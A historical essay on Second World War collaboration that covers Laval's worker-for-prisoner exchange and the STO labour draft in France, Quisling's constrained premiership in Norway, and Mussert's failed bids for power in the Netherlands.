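In May 1942 Sauckel, Hitler's labour chief, demanded 250,000 workers from France. Laval offered to encourage volunteers if Germany released prisoners. He got one prisoner for every three skilled workers, a much worse rate than he had hoped for. He announced the scheme in a broadcast on 22 June 1942, in which he also said he wished for a German victory.

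Sauckel wanted 250,000 workers from Laval, including 150,000 skilled workers, and only the skilled workers counted towards the exchange. At three skilled workers per prisoner, France would get back 50,000 prisoners, or one for every five workers sent. Accounts of the agreement differ because some give only the number of skilled workers, 150,000, while others, such as the Musée de la Libération's *Affiche « La relève continue »*, give the full 250,000.

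Shorter accounts, such as Archives nationales du monde du travail's *De la relève au STO* (2025), mention only the exchange of three workers for one prisoner, which makes the bargain sound better than it was. *Working in the Enemy's Country* (Spina, 2017) gives the full terms, under which the workers had to be specialists and the released prisoner a peasant. A factory worker who volunteered would therefore probably free a stranger from the countryside.

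The first exchange took place at Compiègne, north of Paris, on 11 August 1942. Vichy staged it as a popular celebration, and Laval made a speech as trains of returning prisoners and departing workers met at the station. Vichy then put an extract from the speech on a poster to attract more volunteers. Photographers followed some of the released men home. They showed Maurice Courtin, one of the farmers whose release Laval had promised, back on his land near Orléans.

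### Too few volunteers

By the end of September 1942 only 17,000 skilled workers and 32,500 others had agreed to go, according to Spina. At the official rate, the skilled men had earned the release of fewer than 5,700 prisoners. The Musée de la Libération puts the eventual number of volunteers at about 70,000, still far below the target.

Germany was partly to blame for the shortage, because it had treated earlier volunteers badly. From 1940, many French people had signed contracts to work there, often because they were unemployed. Spina writes that most employers ignored the contracts, assigning workers to different jobs at lower wages and sometimes separating couples who had been told they could stay together. The workers' letters home discouraged others from following. By June 1942 about 45,000 workers, one in four, had broken their contracts.

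On 1 April 1942 Berlin announced a general wage cut for French workers, and on 20 May it extended all temporary contracts indefinitely, so people who had volunteered for a few months could no longer leave. When Laval asked the French a month later to volunteer for the same employers, anyone who knew a worker in Germany had good reason to distrust the terms.

### From volunteers to compulsion

Sauckel responded by demanding compulsory labour, and Vichy complied. A law of 4 September 1942 allowed the government to assign men aged 18 to 50, and single women aged 21 to 35, to any work it considered necessary. The law of 16 February 1943 created the Service du travail obligatoire (STO), which called up whole age groups of young men. French labour inspectors did much of the early work. CHATEFP's *L'inspection du travail et la main d'oeuvre sous l'Occupation* (2020), a history produced for the labour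 ministry, dates the creation of this system to between May and September 1942. A separate STO commissariat took over from the inspectors in spring 1943.

Under the new laws, France sent 600,000 to 650,000 people to Germany between September 1942 and the summer of 1944. According to the doctoral thesis *France and its population confronted to the compulsory labor draft (1942-1945)*, France was the only occupied country that supplied every man Germany demanded, at least until the summer of 1943. Mass evasion began only after that.

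Compulsion also weakened Vichy's position in the exchange. Laval had presented the relève as a voluntary sacrifice by workers for prisoners, but once workers were forced to go, Germany no longer needed to offer prisoners to persuade them. It still returned some, and ECPAD has photographs of a ceremony at Compiègne in June 1943 for a group that included men released under the relève. But the number of departing workers grew much faster than the number of returning prisoners.

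### Transformation

In 1943 Germany offered Vichy an even smaller concession. For each French worker who arrived in Germany, one prisoner of war could become a civilian worker. He would leave the camp and gain some freedom of movement, but he would keep working in Germany. About 221,000 prisoners accepted this "transformation".

Transforming prisoners of war into civilian workers allowed Germany to withdraw some 30,000 guards for other duties. Académie de Nantes' *Travailleurs contraints pendant la seconde guerre mondiale* adds that transformed men could work in arms factories, which international law forbade for prisoners of war. Germany had often broken that rule, as it did at Schweinfurt, but no longer had to.

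The prisoners chose transformation because it promised better conditions, but Woehrle's comparison of prisoners with STO workers suggests the financial gain may have been small. A prisoner at Schweinfurt received food, lodging and clothing and could send some of his pay home each month, while an STO worker had to pay for his own food, lodging and clothing and had little left to send.

The greater risk was legal, because a transformed prisoner gave up the protection of the Geneva Convention and came under the ordinary German police. Spina estimates that up to 6,000 French workers, including some transformed prisoners, ended up in concentration camps. Between 30,000 and 50,000 spent at least three weeks in "re-education" labour camps, where the authorities punished disobedience, slow work and attempts to escape.

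### What the bargaining achieved

| Route | Date | Number of men | Bargaining or German convenience? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First releases | Summer 1940 | About 200,000 | Convenience; Germany had too few camps |
| Needed occupations | From autumn 1940 | Part of nearly 400,000 | Both; the men kept the French economy and services running |
| Fathers of four, eldest brothers, First World War veterans | From early 1941 | Part of the same total | Mostly bargaining, though many remained on captivity leave |
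| The sick | Throughout | Part of the same total | A legal duty that also suited Germany |
| Specialists under the Paris Protocols | 1941 | About 6,800 | Bargaining |
| North Africans held in France | December 1941 | 10,000 | Probably convenience, given Germany's propaganda aims |
| Relève | From August 1942 | About 100,000 | Bargaining, but many of the men were old or sick |
| Transformation | From 1943 | About 221,000, who stayed in Germany | Mostly convenience; none of them went home |

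Germany kept its side of the relève, the exchange of French workers for prisoners of war, at least in numbers. The original agreement provided for 50,000 prisoners, and about twice that number returned as the scheme continued. The terms were bad for France, but Laval had accepted the rate of exchange and knew that unskilled workers would not count.

Germany came closer to cheating in its choice of prisoners. Laval had promised the French their peasant soldiers, and men like Courtin did return. But many of the others were too old or sick to work, and Germany was glad to be rid of them. Some should already have gone home under the earlier quotas, so Vichy was sending workers in exchange for releases that Germany already owed. Nobody has established exactly how many such prisoners there were. If they made up a large part of the 100,000, France gained considerably less from the relève than the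 total suggests.

What France gave in return, by contrast, is fairly clear. From the summer of 1942 onwards, it sent at least six workers to Germany, including both volunteers and conscripts, for every prisoner who came back under the relève. Many of the workers were young men whom Germany had not previously held, so the number of French people in its power rose. In 1945, according to ECPAD, France had to bring home nearly a million prisoners of war and about 700,000 STO workers.

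After the liberation, Laval argued that Sauckel would have taken the workers anyway, and that he had at least obtained some prisoners in return. The argument has some force, because Germany was rounding up workers by the million in Poland and the Soviet Union and gave nothing in return. But in France, Germany relied on Laval's government for the laws, records and officials it used to find the men, and for the first year Sauckel got everyone he asked for.

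## How much power did Quisling get in Norway?

Vidkun Quisling headed a government in Norway twice, for six days in April 1940 and from 1 February 1942 until the German surrender. The second time, he could make laws, fill public offices and run much of the civil administration. He never got the peace treaty and sovereignty he asked for, and Josef Terboven, the Reichskommissar, remained his superior.

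Quisling was a marginal politician before the war. He was an army officer who had organised famine relief in Soviet Ukraine, and he served as defence minister from 1931 to 1933 before founding NS. The party won about 2 per cent of the vote in 1933 and slightly fewer votes in 1936. It never won a seat in the Storting, the Norwegian parliament.

### Berlin, December 1939

In December 1939 Quisling went to Berlin and met Grand Admiral Erich Raeder, the commander of the German navy. According to the minutes in *Fuhrer conference 12 12 39* (1939), he told Raeder that Norway had signed a secret treaty with Britain in case it was drawn into the war. No such treaty existed, but Raeder had reasons to listen. *The Kriegsmarine, Quisling and Terboven* (Mispelkamp, 1985) shows that some German naval officers had long wanted Norwegian bases for attacking British shipping. Germany also depended on Swedish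 iron ore, which came through the Norwegian port of Narvik in winter.

The next day Raeder told Hitler that Quisling had "made a reliable impression", according to the *Report of the Commander in Chief of the Navy to the Führer* (1939). Raeder suggested that the armed forces plan an occupation with Quisling's help, at Norway's invitation or by force.

Hitler met Quisling on 14 December, by Raeder's dating, and again four days later. Alfred Rosenberg, who then ran the Nazi Party's foreign policy office, had helped arrange the visit. According to Rosenberg's report, which PHDN reprints from the Nuremberg trial, Hitler repeatedly said he would prefer Norway to stay neutral. In another report, Rosenberg listed Germany's offers to Quisling as foreign currency and deliveries of coal and sugar to Norway.

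Quisling wanted much more. According to the second report, he proposed training a group of his men in Germany and bringing them to Oslo on the coal barges with German special troops. They would seize his leading opponents, including King Haakon VII, and he would then formally ask Germany to occupy the country. Rosenberg saw many dangers in the plan, and the response in Berlin was cool. Germany did pay the subsidy, though Rosenberg was still chasing the second instalment in late February. Hitler does not appear to have promised Quisling an office.

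Quisling may still have influenced the decision to invade. According to Raeder's record, read out at Nuremberg and reproduced by the Mazal Library (1945), Hitler ordered preparations for a Norwegian operation because of the talk on 14 December, but this was only an order to plan. Ziemke, in *The German Decision To Invade Norway and Denmark*, describes Hitler moving from near indifference to determination over six months of debate among his commanders. The Germans did not tell Quisling when the invasion would come, although their intelligence officers summoned him to Copenhagen on 31 March and asked him about Norway's defences.

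### Six days in April 1940

German troops landed on 9 April. Hitler planned for the existing government to accept the occupation and the King to keep his throne, and the German Foreign Ministry would have preferred to keep to that plan. But the Norwegians sank the cruiser *Blücher*, which was carrying much of the staff meant to take over the administration, and the King and ministers escaped from Oslo.

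That afternoon Hans-Wilhelm Scheidt, Rosenberg's agent in Oslo, told Quisling that Hitler would approve if he formed a government. At about half past seven, Quisling announced on the radio that he was prime minister and cancelled the order to mobilise. Hitler recognised him within a day.

Few Norwegians obeyed him. The colonel he ordered to arrest the legal government ignored the order, and so did the Oslo chief of police. On 10 April the German ambassador, Curt Bräuer, asked King Haakon to appoint Quisling. The King told his ministers that neither the people nor the Storting had confidence in Quisling, and that he would abdicate rather than appoint him. The ministers supported the King and called on Norwegians to keep fighting.

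Quisling had become an obstacle because his government gave Norwegians another reason to resist. On 15 April Bräuer replaced him with an Administrative Council, formed by members of the Supreme Court, which the Germans hoped the King would accept. Hitler wrote to thank Quisling and promised him a position in a future government, without saying which one or when.

The King rejected the council too. Borgersrud points out in *9 April revised* that neither Quisling's government nor the council had ended the resistance, and that Hitler turned to direct German rule as a third attempt. On 24 April Hitler appointed Terboven, the Nazi Party chief in Essen, as Reichskommissar.

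### Terboven and the acting ministers

Terboven wanted neither Quisling nor his party in government. In the summer of 1940 he negotiated with leading members of the Storting, who could give a new government a legitimacy that NS lacked. On 25 June he made Quisling step down as party leader and leave for Germany. Raeder and Rosenberg argued for Quisling there, and he returned to Norway with Hitler's support after meeting him on 16 August.

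The dispute over Quisling's role continued into September. According to *September 1940*, an amateur timeline of the occupation, Terboven advised Hitler on 4 September against working with NS or giving Quisling any position. The next day Quisling asked Hitler for an NS majority in the government and for Terboven's replacement. On 7 September Hitler decided to keep both men and let the talks with the Norwegians continue.

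At a meeting two days later, a majority of the parliamentarians were ready to accept the German demand to set the King aside. But the talks failed, and on 25 September Terboven stopped seeking parliamentary consent. He banned every party except NS and appointed 13 acting ministers. *When dictatorship supplanted democracy*, an account by the Norwegian parliament (the Storting), calls this a coup.

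Nine of the 13 belonged to NS, and six had been on Quisling's list of ministers in April. Quisling was not one of the 13 and did not head the new body, although Time's *Norway Commission State* reported that he did. According to the Norwegian Government's *Illegal ministers in Oslo 1940-1942*, the ministers had restricted authority, none of them was the leading minister, and Quisling had no formal influence on their work. Terboven had also closed the foreign and defence ministries and the prime minister's office.

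Quisling found informal ways to take part in government. Every Thursday from October he met the NS ministers, at first in the party's office and then in the prime minister's empty office. In early 1941 he also attended their Friday conferences as party leader, but the senior minister presided.

In December 1940 Quisling agreed to raise Norwegian volunteers for the SS. He believed that if Norwegians fought for Germany, Germany would have no reason to annex their country. He received little in return. During 1941 Terboven gave the acting ministers the full title of minister and allowed the party secretariat more independence.

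### The navy's support for Quisling

Quisling's strongest supporter inside Norway was Hermann Boehm, the admiral commanding the German navy there. Mispelkamp traces Boehm's quarrel with Terboven to late June 1940, when Terboven tried to bring both the Norwegian administration and NS under his control. Boehm wanted Quisling to lead a partly self-governing country, while Terboven wanted at most a figurehead.

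The quarrel had reached Berlin by November 1940, when the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, wrote in his diary that Hitler was not very satisfied with Terboven's work. Goebbels thought the navy had probably misled Hitler. In March 1941 the Allies raided the Lofoten Islands, and Boehm and Terboven blamed each other for the failure to stop them. Mispelkamp finds that the dispute then became largely a clash of personalities, and that it continued after Quisling became premier. It ended in early 1943, when Raeder gave up command of the navy and Boehm lost his post.

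Harold Knudsen, Quisling's secretary, later claimed that such disagreements among the Germans had let Quisling choose whatever suited Norway best. That seems far too generous. The navy and Rosenberg saved Quisling's career in the summer of 1940, but none of his patrons could get rid of Terboven, who answered directly to Hitler. Mispelkamp also judges that the dispute was more about form than substance. If so, even Boehm was probably not offering Norway real independence.

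### What the premiership contained

In January 1942 Terboven told Quisling that Hitler had approved a transfer of power. The Germans had originally intended to give the new government sovereignty, but by the middle of the month Hitler had decided to keep the Reichskommissariat, Terboven's administration. Terboven insisted that it would stay until there was peace.

Quisling nevertheless took office on 1 February as *ministerpresident*, or premier, at a ceremony in Akershus Castle in Oslo. He called it a decisive step towards Norway's complete independence. According to the Norwegian Government's *Illegal Vidkun Quisling government in Oslo 1942-1945*, however, the occupation authorities and NS had agreed that he would take over only parts of the responsibility for the civil administration. Quisling claimed all the authority that the constitution gave the King and the Storting, and held his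 cabinet meetings in the Royal Palace.

| Field | What Quisling's government had | What Germany kept |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Power to pass laws without a parliament: 231 in 1942, 166 in 1943 and 139 in 1944 | Terboven's power to issue his own decrees and overrule the government |
| Appointments | Ministers, officials and mayors | Terboven's own German administration alongside the ministries |
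| Party politics | An NS monopoly, and a cabinet made up entirely of NS members | Hitler's final say over whether NS governed at all |
| Police | The Norwegian police, under the NS minister Jonas Lie | The German security police |
| Armed force | The Hird, the party's paramilitary wing, but no national army | All German troops and bases in Norway |
| Foreign policy | No foreign ministry and no treaty with Germany | All diplomacy |

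Some of these powers were real. In 1944, for example, Quisling dismissed three of his ministers. His control of the police was less secure than it appeared, because Lie also led the Norwegian branch of the SS and so had ties to Himmler. Quisling could not carry out his own foreign policy. In spring 1941 he had proposed retaking Greenland with a hundred men, which the Germans thought unworkable. In March 1944 he urged a German general to invade Sweden, again without result.

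Quisling's government used its powers against Norway's Jews. It restored the constitutional ban on Jews entering the country. On 26 October 1942 it passed a law confiscating Jewish property, and the same day Norwegian police and Hird members helped the Germans arrest about 300 Jewish men. A month later the Germans deported many of them and their families to Auschwitz, where the SS murdered most of them. According to his biographer, Hans Fredrik Dahl, Quisling may not have known the exact date of the first transport, but he later presented the deportations to Norwegians as his own initiative, to show loyalty to Germany. Germany made no political concession in return.

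### The campaign against the teachers

Four days after taking office, Quisling signed two laws. One required children to serve in the NS youth organisation, which was modelled on the Hitler Youth. The other put all teachers into a new association under party control. He needed both to raise a generation that accepted the regime.

Parents protested in large numbers, teachers refused to join the association, and the clergy resigned from their state posts. The government closed the schools for a month, and in March Norwegian police arrested around 1,100 teachers. The authorities sent about 500 of them to Kirkenes, in the far north, to do construction work for the German forces.

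The arrests did not break the opposition. On 1 May the German High Command noted that organised resistance to Quisling had begun. Terboven now had good evidence for his old argument that NS could not win over the country, and that giving it more power would only cause trouble for the occupation.

### The request for a peace treaty

Quisling met Hitler in Berlin on 13 February 1942, less than two weeks after becoming premier. He wanted a peace treaty that would end the occupation and recognise Norway as a sovereign state. In return Norway would become Germany's ally, join the Anti-Comintern Pact against the Soviet Union, and reintroduce conscription so that its troops could fight beside the Germans. He also proposed a European union with a common currency, which Germany would lead but not dominate.

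Hitler wanted no permanent agreement before the end of the war. He also planned a Germanic Reich into which an independent Norway would hardly have fitted. On 5 April, in remarks that Mispelkamp quotes, he said one should make it plain to northern peoples such as the Norwegians that "what we're building is the Germanic Reich", and that Germany would be only its most powerful source of strength.

On 11 August, after the teachers' resistance, Hitler postponed all further peace talks until after the war. He also forbade Quisling to write to him directly, so Quisling had to go through officials, including the man he wanted removed. *August 1942* (Gando, 2013), a page of the same amateur timeline, records an order to Terboven that day to control Quisling and maintain order in Norway.

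Quisling seems to have tried to get around the ban. Papers Past's *Appeal to Hitler* reproduces an October 1942 press report about a secret letter in which he said he could not continue unless Terboven left. According to the report, neither Hitler nor Martin Bormann, his party deputy, replied. The story reached London from a correspondent in Stockholm, and nobody has confirmed it, but it fits what is known of Quisling's position.

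### The statement of 1943 and the last meeting

In the spring of 1943, after the German defeat at Stalingrad, Quisling hoped to regain Hitler's respect by finding more Norwegian volunteers. In April he gave a speech attacking Germany's refusal to reveal its postwar plans for Europe, and then took the complaint to Hitler in person. Hitler was unmoved by some accounts, but by others he promised at this meeting that Norway would regain its independence after the war.

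The better-documented statement came on 26 September, when Terboven read leading NS members in Oslo a message from Hitler. Papers Past's *Hitler Proclaims Fanatical Resolve* shows that the foreign press concentrated on the message's appeal to fight on against Bolshevism. But the message also committed Hitler to a free Norway after a German victory, which was more than he publicly offered any other occupied country. This was an assurance in the sense used here. It transferred no power during the war, and Hitler alone would have decided what "free" meant. Italy's surrender to the Allies earlier that month had also given him a new reason to encourage his remaining partners.

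In January 1945, by Dahl's account, Quisling made a last attempt to gain more autonomy and an end to German interference, offering continued Norwegian support in return. Hitler instead confirmed the scorched-earth policy in northern Norway, under which German troops were destroying homes and forcing out the inhabitants. During the visit Quisling refused to approve the execution of thousands of alleged saboteurs, and Terboven stormed out of the meeting. Quisling reportedly wept when he later described the trip to a friend. He thought that without a settlement Norwegians would always remember him as a traitor.

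### Did Germany cheat him?

Hitler encouraged Quisling and then disappointed him. He recognised Quisling's government in April 1940 but abandoned it within a week. He assured Quisling of a position but left him without one for almost two years. The peace talks of 1942 raised hopes that Hitler apparently did not intend to fulfil, since he was also talking about a Germanic Reich that would include Norway.

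Germany made Quisling very few actual promises. It paid the subsidy offered in 1939, and he eventually received the position Hitler had mentioned. The assurance of 1943 depended on a German victory that never came, so nobody can say whether Hitler would have honoured it, though his earlier remarks give little reason to think he would have.

The other explanation is that Quisling could not supply the public consent that Germany most wanted from a Norwegian leader. The events of 1940 strongly support this. The Germans first tried to work with the King's government, the Administrative Council and the Storting, and gave NS most of the ministries only after these attempts failed. A Stockholm report of October 1941, in Papers Past's *Plans for Norway*, described an agreement to withdraw the German civil administration after the war if NS had won enough popular support. That report is also unconfirmed,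 but the condition is plausible.

NS never came close to winning such support. Its membership rose to a little over 30,000 during the occupation, in a country of about three million people. Many Norwegians shunned party members socially. Quisling argued that the hostility was really aimed at the Germans and would fade once they handed him power. He had a point, since a premier who had got German troops to leave would have looked less like a puppet. But Hitler would have had to give up control of Norway to test the theory, and after the teachers' resistance he had even less reason to risk it.

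But the teachers' campaign cannot explain why Hitler refused Quisling a peace treaty. Hitler had decided to keep Terboven in place before the campaign began, and he also refused Vichy a wartime treaty, although Pétain was far more popular than Quisling. Hitler was probably never willing to grant Quisling sovereignty. Quisling's failure to win over Norwegians probably does explain why he took office so late and why he lost his direct access to Hitler in August 1942.

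Quisling (1945) said in *Forsvarstale i lagmannsretten*, his speech to the court at his trial on 7 September, that he had never sought power in Norway and had never asked the Germans for money. He added that ruling a country of three million people would have meant little to anyone who really wanted power. He recalled that Terboven had called Rosenberg "ein Schwein". Quisling himself praised Rosenberg for working for Norway's freedom and called it a riddle that Rosenberg had not prevailed.

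The speech is poor evidence for what happened in December 1939. Quisling told the court that he had never discussed a German occupation, but Rosenberg reported that he had a detailed plan for one. The speech also fits badly with Quisling's own testimony in August. According to the Northern Advocate's *Evidence Of Quisling's Pre-War Intrigues* (1945), he said then that he wanted the Germans to arrive before the British and French, and to make their occupation as smooth as possible.

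Quisling was most indignant about a witness who claimed that Hitler had called him a little rubber pig to be inflated as needed. He called this a shameful lie and insisted that Hitler had felt the deepest respect for him. A Norwegian firing squad executed Quisling on 24 October 1945.

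## Did Mussert ever govern the Netherlands?

Anton Mussert never governed the Netherlands. Germany gave his party, the NSB, a political monopoly and many public offices, and in December 1942 Hitler gave him the title of leader of the Dutch people. But Seyss-Inquart, the Reichskommissar, could ignore Mussert's advice.

Mussert was a hydraulic engineer who founded the NSB in Utrecht in December 1931. It won almost 8 per cent of the vote in the provincial elections of 1935, far more than Quisling's party ever won, but only 4.2 per cent in the parliamentary elections two years later. By the spring of 1940 its membership had fallen from over 50,000 to about 29,000. Kwiet's *Reichskommissariat Niederlande* (1968) reports that Mussert was still telling German military intelligence that he had 50,000 men.

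### A Greater Netherlands in a Germanic league

Mussert set out his aims in a memorandum to Hitler dated 27 August 1940, summarised in van den Berg's *Anton Musserts verzekeringspolis voor Nederland* (2017). He proposed a league of Germanic peoples, from Norway to parts of Switzerland, with Hitler as its leader and a common army and economy. One member would be a Greater Netherlands that reunited the Dutch with the Flemings, a union the Flemish VNV also wanted. Mussert expected to lead this state, which would keep its independence within the league. Hitler wanted a Greater Germanic Reich instead, though he had not decided how to build it.

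Mussert had expected office as soon as the Germans arrived. On 17 May 1940, two days after the Dutch army surrendered, he proposed to a German lieutenant who was visiting him that the Germans handle foreign policy, defence and the colonies for the time being, and that the NSB get the other ministries. The proposal had no effect. The German army had already banned a radio speech he planned to give, and on 21 May he complained in his diary that the German authorities had shown no trace of goodwill.

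Hitler had met Mussert once, for half an hour in 1936, and had shown no interest in him since. On 25 May he wrote to Mussolini that Mussert had apparently been shot. The dead man was Mussert's brother, an army colonel who did not belong to the NSB. Dutch officers had taken him for a traitor.

### Why Seyss-Inquart kept the Dutch civil servants

The Queen and her ministers had escaped to London, but the secretaries-general, the permanent heads of the ministries, had stayed behind. When Seyss-Inquart took office on 29 May, he told them they could resign if they disagreed with him, but that he would not tolerate sabotage. They consulted the Dutch commander, General Henri Winkelman, and agreed to continue. *Het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden in de Tweede Wereldoorlog* (De Jong, 1972), the official Dutch history of the war, describes them as administering the country under German supervision and in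 many respects on German guidelines.

An NSB government would have put this arrangement at risk. According to a German record of 21 May that Kwiet quotes, one secretary-general had warned that he and his colleagues would not obey a National Socialist government formed by the Germans or under their protection. Seyss-Inquart therefore probably could not have put Mussert's party in power and kept an experienced administration. Kwiet and van den Berg also think Quisling's failure in April had made Hitler wary of backing another unpopular local leader.

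Hitler had told Seyss-Inquart to respect Dutch independence for the time being and to win the Dutch over to Germany. He hoped that mild treatment would help keep the Dutch East Indies out of British hands. According to a German Foreign Office note of 25 May, Seyss-Inquart also had orders to let a National Socialist government form "at a suitable time", if possible. Nobody seems to have told Mussert about this, and the order as recorded did not name him.

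Seyss-Inquart first looked for a partner with a broader following than the NSB. He wanted it to look as if the Dutch were adopting National Socialism on their own, and in July 1940 he put his hopes in a new mass movement, the Nederlandse Unie (Dutch Union). Many of its members joined because it was not the NSB. That month the German security service reported that most Dutch people still rejected every National Socialist movement.

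In August Mussert tried to gain power by constitutional means. He proposed that the Council of State, the country's highest advisory body, make him regent in the Queen's absence. He could then fill the council with NSB members and open peace negotiations with Germany. Seyss-Inquart refused outright.

### Rost van Tonningen and the Dutch SS

Mussert's rivals inside the NSB had better German connections than he did. The most prominent was Meinoud Rost van Tonningen, who had joined in 1936 and represented the party in parliament. He favoured the SS plan for a Greater Germanic Reich. The Dutch government had interned him shortly before the invasion. He returned on 2 June 1940 and met Himmler and Reichskommissar Seyss-Inquart the same evening, three days before Mussert's first interview with Seyss-Inquart.

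Seyss-Inquart put Rost van Tonningen in charge of the socialist organisations to bring their members over to National Socialism. Mussert suspected that the Germans wanted to build up a party that could absorb the NSB. The attempt failed, as a chapter by De Jong shows. But in 1941 Rost van Tonningen, who wanted Mussert to fail, became president of the central bank and secretary-general of finance, which made him the most powerful NSB member in the administration. His predecessor at the bank had resigned over the German decision to abolish currency controls between the Netherlands and Germany, which made it easier for Germans to buy up Dutch goods.

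Himmler also wanted a Dutch SS. On 9 June 1940 his recruiting chief, Gottlob Berger, told Mussert that Hitler had ordered the creation of an SS regiment called Westland. Mussert wondered in his diary whether the name meant annexation. He refused to help, and for months he also resisted setting up a political SS inside his own party. He gave way on the political SS in September because Seyss-Inquart offered in return to help him get a meeting with Hitler. Henk Feldmeijer, an NSB member loyal to Himmler, commanded the new organisation.

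Mussert got his meeting later that month. According to notes by his deputy, Cornelis van Geelkerken, Hitler liked the idea of a league and said Seyss-Inquart would help Mussert eventually become leader of the Netherlands. Mussert also understood him to mean that Germany would take nothing from the Dutch. This was only an assurance, and Hitler said in the same conversation that he could consider only the interests of his own people, but Mussert relied on it for the rest of the war. He came to believe that Himmler, not Hitler, wanted annexation.

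Mussert looked for other allies against the SS, with little success. At a rally in June 1940 he had given Göring the NSB's great bronze bell. *Musserts grote vergissing (1937)* (Meyers, 1981) calls the gift a tactical move. When he finally saw Göring in September 1941, he brought historical maps to show that the Netherlands had been independent of the Holy Roman Empire. Göring was not interested, and said that German and Dutch were the same to him.

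Mussert's only real supporter among the Germans was Fritz Schmidt, the commissioner for political affairs, whom De Jong describes as Seyss-Inquart's closest political aide. Schmidt was also Martin Bormann's agent and needed the NSB in the Nazi Party's struggle with the SS. Mussert continued to trust Schmidt even after his own propaganda chief told him in September 1941 that Schmidt had dismissed Dutch independence as unattainable in a speech in Germany.

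### Recruits and oaths

From February 1941, Mussert recruited for the Waffen-SS, the military branch of the SS. He hoped his followers would come home as trained soldiers and strengthen the case for an independent Netherlands. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union, he also recruited for a Dutch legion. In August he ordered all NSB men to join the party militia, the WA, so that existing militiamen could leave for the front. He spoke of three regiments that would form the first Dutch division.

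The SS, not Mussert, trained and commanded these men, and they swore loyalty to Hitler. By the usual estimates, between 20,000 and 25,000 Dutchmen served in the Waffen-SS. Each NSB member who joined left Mussert with one fewer man to use at home, and he seems to have been aware of this. In March 1942 Hanns Rauter, the head of the SS and police in the Netherlands, told Himmler that Mussert was sending few WA men because he hoped to take power in May.

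Himmler also wanted the political SS to swear an oath to Hitler. Mussert objected in a second memorandum in July 1941. He understood why soldiers had to take the oath, but feared that Rauter would use Feldmeijer's men in the police. He wrote that the Netherlands would become a German colony if Germans decided how the Dutch ran their police and schools. Seyss-Inquart did not forward the memorandum and threatened to limit his dealings with Mussert to formal contacts. But Rauter postponed the oath because he still needed the NSB to find recruits.

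Mussert then offered to swear loyalty himself, and did so on 12 December 1941. He swore to Hitler as leader of the Germanic peoples rather than as German head of state, a distinction he thought preserved Dutch independence. By Mussert's later account, Hitler promised never to ask anything of him that conflicted with Dutch interests. Hitler also told him that Flanders leaned towards Germany, and Mussert concluded that the Greater Netherlands would have to wait. The NSB's newspaper did not mention the oath. Feldmeijer's men took their oath the following May.

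### The only legal party

Two days after Mussert's oath, the NSB celebrated its tenth anniversary. Seyss-Inquart announced that the only Dutch political will he recognised was that of the NSB, and he dissolved all other political organisations. These included the Nederlandse Unie, which had disappointed him, and some tiny parties that wanted annexation and had long annoyed Mussert.

The monopoly eliminated rival parties but gave Mussert no powers of government. Seyss-Inquart still issued the decrees, and the secretaries-general still ran the ministries. The ban on other parties did not affect the SS, Mussert's most dangerous competitor, because it was not a party.

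Mussert hoped for more after Quisling became premier in February 1942. Rauter expected him to make his bid between 10 and 14 May. On 11 May, Mussert's forty-eighth birthday, Seyss-Inquart sent him a book weighing at least 15 kilograms. According to tweedewereldoorlog.nl's *German Birthday Gift*, it was *Die Niederlande und das Reich*, a collection of documents from four centuries, and Seyss-Inquart meant it to promote the historical ties between the Netherlands and Germany.

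In September Seyss-Inquart considered making Mussert prime minister, and he became more serious about it after Mussert promised 300,000 Dutchmen for the eastern front, a number nobody could have delivered. Van den Berg suggests that Seyss-Inquart may have wanted a counterweight to the SS. In August Hitler had given Himmler authority to negotiate with all "Germanic" groups in the Netherlands, Belgium, Denmark and Norway. Hitler rejected the plan to appoint Mussert in October and said he would settle the future of the Netherlands later. Mussert later claimed that the talks had failed because he insisted on separating the police from the SS.

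### Leader of the Dutch people

When Mussert saw Hitler again on 10 December 1942, he wanted a binding statement about the future of the Dutch state and a share in all domestic decisions. According to Bormann's minutes, Hitler talked at length about Bolshevism and then refused. He said that Quisling had caused nothing but trouble and that it would have been better if Quisling's government had never existed. He also said he could make no promises for the future, and he thought a league of separate states would fall apart.

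In Mussert's own, more favourable report, Hitler called him the leader of the Dutch people and said he would take no decisions about the country without discussing them with Mussert first. Mussert had not invented the title, which carried no powers of its own. Bormann did not record it, but Seyss-Inquart confirmed it in public a few days later.

On 30 January 1943 Seyss-Inquart added a decree requiring German offices below his own to obtain Mussert's approval when carrying out measures and in questions of personnel. Mussert thought he now had a veto. He appointed a group of deputies for different areas of policy and called it the Secretariat of State. The NSB's newspaper described it so fully that readers could have taken it for a working cabinet. But the decree did not bind Seyss-Inquart, who could set aside anything the secretariat recommended. The secretariat also had no ministries, which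 remained under the secretaries-general.

### NSB mayors and officials

Some party members held offices with more practical authority than Mussert's title gave him. In the autumn of 1941 the occupiers abolished the municipal councils and provincial assemblies, so mayors no longer answered to elected councillors. NSB members became mayors of Rotterdam, The Hague and Utrecht. By the usual estimates, NSB mayors ran about a third of municipalities by 1944, covering more than half the population. Other members became provincial commissioners, police chiefs and secretaries-general.

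An NSB mayor could hire party friends and make life unpleasant for opponents. He also had to carry out German orders, including finding workers for Germany and helping with measures against the Jews. The Germans could dismiss him, and he took his instructions from the administration. As party leader, Mussert could influence NSB mayors, and after January 1943 he could object to appointments, but he could not direct the mayors as a head of government would have.

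In *15 December*, a wartime diary entry on DBNL, the diarist wrote bitterly that anyone who wore a black shirt could now become a mayor or police chief, and that in exchange Mussert had to supply cannon fodder for the eastern front.

### The last appeals to Hitler

By May 1943 Mussert had realised how little his title meant, and he began a third memorandum to Hitler, complaining about German imperialism and the SS. Late that month Seyss-Inquart told Rauter and Feldmeijer that he would like to see Mussert disappear from politics, although he still needed the NSB. On 5 June Mussert lost his temper at a closed party meeting and accused Feldmeijer, who was present, of working for annexation. Schmidt died a few weeks later. The Germans called it suicide, but Mussert believed the SS had murdered him.

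Hitler was too busy to see Mussert, so Seyss-Inquart sent him to Himmler. At their meeting on 8 July, Himmler called the union of the Dutch and Flemings madness. He said that he had worked with Hitler for seventeen years and that Hitler had never hinted at such a plan to either of them. Mussert saw Hitler for the last time on 2 December 1943. Hitler told him that he did not want to take away anyone's Dutch nationality, but would not say how the Germanic peoples were to be joined.

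Many NSB members fled to Germany in September 1944. In November Mussert sent one more memorandum, proposing a "core Europe" made up largely of the territory Germany still held. He received no reply.

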